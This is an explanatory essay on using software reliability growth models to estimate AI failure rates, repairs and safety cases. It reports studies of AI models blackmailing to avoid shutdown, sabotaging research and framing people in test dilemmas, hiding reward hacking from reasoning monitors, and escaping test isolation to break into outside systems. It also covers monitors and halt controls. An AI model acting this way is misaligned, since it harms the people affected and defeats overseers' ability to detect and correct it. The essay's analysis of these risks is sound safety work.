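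### Retraining as repair

The logarithmic model requires repairs that lower the failure intensity by a steady fraction on average. Experiments at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, show how much the effect of retraining can vary. In 2025 the company reported that language models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

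| Added training | Millions of tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | 1% |

If each row were a single repair, the drop from 22 to 15 per cent would correspond to a θ of 0.38, and the drop from 22 to 1 per cent to a θ of 3.1. The comparison is rough, because each row is a separate treatment of the original system with a large set of examples. The results also depended on how the researchers prepared those examples. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1.

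The tests also predicted behaviour elsewhere poorly. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, while training on the advice data gave better results in those audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on such similar dilemmas risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

If situations like those in a test account for 2 per cent of all failures in use, retraining that prevents 95 per cent of those failures lowers the total by only 1.9 per cent. The value of θ would then be about 3 when measured in the test but about 0.02 in use.

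Retraining can have broader effects if developers measure a failure in several ways. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on three to five tests at once. The score was a geometric mean across the tests, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of them.

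For all ten failures, the best method also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on a language model up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Choosing the best of about 150 methods exaggerates its score on the tests used for the choice, but not on the unseen test.

Other work at Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a language model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two language models given identical alignment training adopted different values because they had previously learned from different documents about how they should behave. A θ from one generation of AI may therefore not hold for the next,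 although Christenson could reuse his from one release of telephone software to another.

Because the effects of repairs vary so much, a model that treats the effect of each repair as random, such as the Littlewood–Verrall model, may fit the failure record better than a smooth logarithmic curve.

### Users, attackers and new abilities

The operational profile of a language model changes over time, partly because attackers look for inputs that make it fail. Suppose ordinary queries cause one failure per million, and one query in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds one time in ten. Attackers then cause ten failures per million queries, ten times as many as everyone else. Testers who sampled only ordinary queries would miss all the failures attackers cause. Attackers also try other inputs after a repair, so the repair changes the profile.

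Even a small change in the input can change how a model behaves. In one Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

New abilities can make an old kind of failure more dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An attacker who got Astra to help with this could do very serious harm, whereas one who got a much weaker system to help would probably achieve little.

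The catastrophic share can therefore rise while the failure rate falls. In the earlier table, raising θ from 0.02 to 0.1 cuts the number of further failures from 345 to 69. But if the catastrophic share also rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of a catastrophe increases from 29 to 50 per cent.

The release calculation also leaves out harm done during testing. When Musa's programs failed in a test, the testers mostly just lost time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. More testing of such systems can therefore increase the risk of harm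 before release.

Failures of AI agents may also come in groups, whereas a Poisson process requires independent counts. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same language model often failed together. If catastrophes always came in pairs but their expected number stayed the same, the chance of any occurring would fall from 29 to 16 per cent, but each pair would do twice the damage of a single catastrophe.

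### Failures that nobody notices

Developers can repair only the failures they notice, and they find some of these by reading the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. One failure they look for is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives data on reward hacking from a small training run that was not part of any product. Dragan and Popa (2026) write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally penalised shortcuts in the written reasoning. According to the report's figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more frequent. The share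 of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a fall of 10 per cent and concluded that the system was improving. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

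Unnoticed failures are a problem for a growth model even if their share stays constant. Suppose a developer notices a random quarter of all failures and repairs only those. This has the same effect as dividing θ by four. With a θ of 0.005 instead of 0.02, the system has 1,382 further failures, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 per cent.

The developer notices a quarter of the 1,382 failures, or 345. A developer who noticed every failure would also have counted 345 if θ were 0.02. The noticed failures follow a logarithmic curve in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from the curve how many failures went unnoticed.

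The share of problems that developers notice may well be falling. Lindsey expects problems to become harder to catch by reading outputs and written reasoning, because more of the thinking is not written down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a language model's internal activity directly.

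### Growth models and AI failure records

Statisticians have already applied growth models to some AI failures in the laboratory. Pan and colleagues describe work by Faddi and colleagues, who trained an image classifier, attacked it with deliberately altered images and counted its mistakes over successive rounds of retraining. Growth models that included the strength and mixture of the attacks fit these counts better than those that did not. The classifier's accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered as the training adapted.

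Pan and colleagues cite a study by Li, Krishnan and Padman of how long language-model chatbots under pressure keep giving consistent answers. The study used survival analysis, which models the time until an event, and found that abrupt changes of meaning in the conversation sharply raised the risk of an inconsistent answer. This analysis covers the first failure in a conversation, whereas a growth model covers the effect of repairs over many failures.

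Pan and colleagues think that existing growth models would work for agents that use tools if developers kept suitable records. Developers would have to define a failure in advance, for example as an unsafe use of a tool, and record each one with the system's version and its exposure, measured in hours of work or number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues say that no field repository of this kind exists yet. Public collections of AI incidents lack the exposure figures. If reported incidents rise from 10 to 30 a month while use grows fivefold, the failure rate has fallen by 40 per cent, but someone who saw only the incident reports might think it had tripled.

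### The dispute over repair after release

People who favour learning from successive releases can cite the calculation in which repairs reduce 50,000 expected failures to 345. Only real use exposes a system to its actual operational profile, and users provide far more exposure than testers can. OpenAI proposes agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow, because waiting for perfect rules would delay useful ones.

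This approach has had some success. After finding the blackmail problem, Anthropic developed training that also improved behaviour outside the original tests, and it used such methods for later Claude models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. If early systems can do only limited damage, developers can learn from those systems' failures while the harm is tolerable.

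The main objection is that this kind of repair needs a failure first. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that when an AI could successfully go rogue, meaning escape human control, its motives have to keep it from doing so. Developers can safely observe an AI only where going rogue would fail, and good behaviour there may not carry over to situations where it would succeed. After a successful attempt, they might no longer be able to repair anything. evhub views current systems favourably but also remains very worried about future ones.

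The logarithmic model can make part of this disagreement more precise. The 29 per cent figure assumes that any failure could be catastrophic. Severity could instead depend on the fault, with one fault in 1,000 causing only catastrophic failures and the rest causing none. If the faults have the rates that Miller derived for the logarithmic curve, the chance of at least one catastrophe with repairs is still 29 per cent.

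But the chance is also 29 per cent if the developer freezes the system. This assumes that repairing a harmless fault does not remove a dangerous one, and that a dangerous fault cannot be found until it has caused its first catastrophe. Repairs can then only prevent the same catastrophe from happening again. Learning from minor failures can prevent a first catastrophe only if they reveal the same faults as catastrophic ones, or if retraining against them also removes the dangerous faults.

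Anthropic's experiments provide some evidence for this kind of carry-over. Training a language model to give users good advice made it less likely to commit blackmail when acting as an agent, a very different situation. But training directly on dilemmas had little effect in the separate audits. The AI could not have done any real damage in either set of tests, so the results do not settle what would happen in the situations that concern Carlsmith.

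### What a safety claim can rest on

Developers cannot show that a language model has no faults left, but they can put a limit on its failure rate under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues require such a claim to include a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and the evidence. If a system answers n test queries without a failure, and the queries are a random sample of those it will meet in use, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure probability is at most about

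3/n

A million queries without a failure would support an upper limit of three failures per million queries. Over a billion queries, that limit would still allow 3,000 failures. It holds only for the version of the system and the mix of queries that the developer tested.

The rate also has to be combined with the harm that each failure does. Pan and colleagues measure risk approximately as

P(violation) × average severity of a violation

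They expect most violations by agents to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic. They recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as one would for a junior employee, but giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted account. Its actions should pass through a separate check that it cannot turn off.

Suppose an agent pays invoices, and the bank refuses any payment above 1,000 dollars unless a person approves it. The agent makes 100,000 test payments without a mistake, so its error rate is probably no more than 3 in 100,000. If so, the expected loss over a million similar payments is at most 30,000 dollars. The bank's limit applies to each payment even if the agent's error rate is much higher.

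In the release calculation, a check that stopped 99 per cent of catastrophic actions would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 29 to 0.3 per cent. If it stopped only half of them, the chance would be 16 per cent. A check that uses the same language model as the agent may share its weaknesses, so its record on ordinary mistakes may overstate how well it would stop catastrophic ones. Littlewood and Rushby's very simple second channel was meant to avoid this problem in nuclear power stations.

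OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection. The company isolates AI models during research, monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment when it releases them. It can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so an agent that acts once a second could take at most about 35 more actions after the order. The 35 seconds don't include the time before somebody notices the problem.

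A safety case brings such evidence together. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, which other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be a condition for continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before an AI model moved from research to staff use and again before release.

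A safety case for the invoice agent would have to explain why the test payments resemble real ones, who can change the bank's limit, and what happens after a mistake. Describing the conditions of use and listing the possible harms is much harder for a language model with many uses. A growth model could still help staff plan, for example by estimating how many failures they will have to investigate after release.

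A safety case can also be wrong in ways that the people who write it do not notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the safety research and help build the safety case for each new generation of agents. It argues that the resulting cases could be catastrophically misleading even if the agents do not try to sabotage the research. The automated researchers that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied worked on failures for which public tests already existed, but many questions in a safety case have no such test.

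Outside reviewers may find mistakes that a developer has missed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure workspace, a procedure for resolving disputes and rules for publishing the findings.
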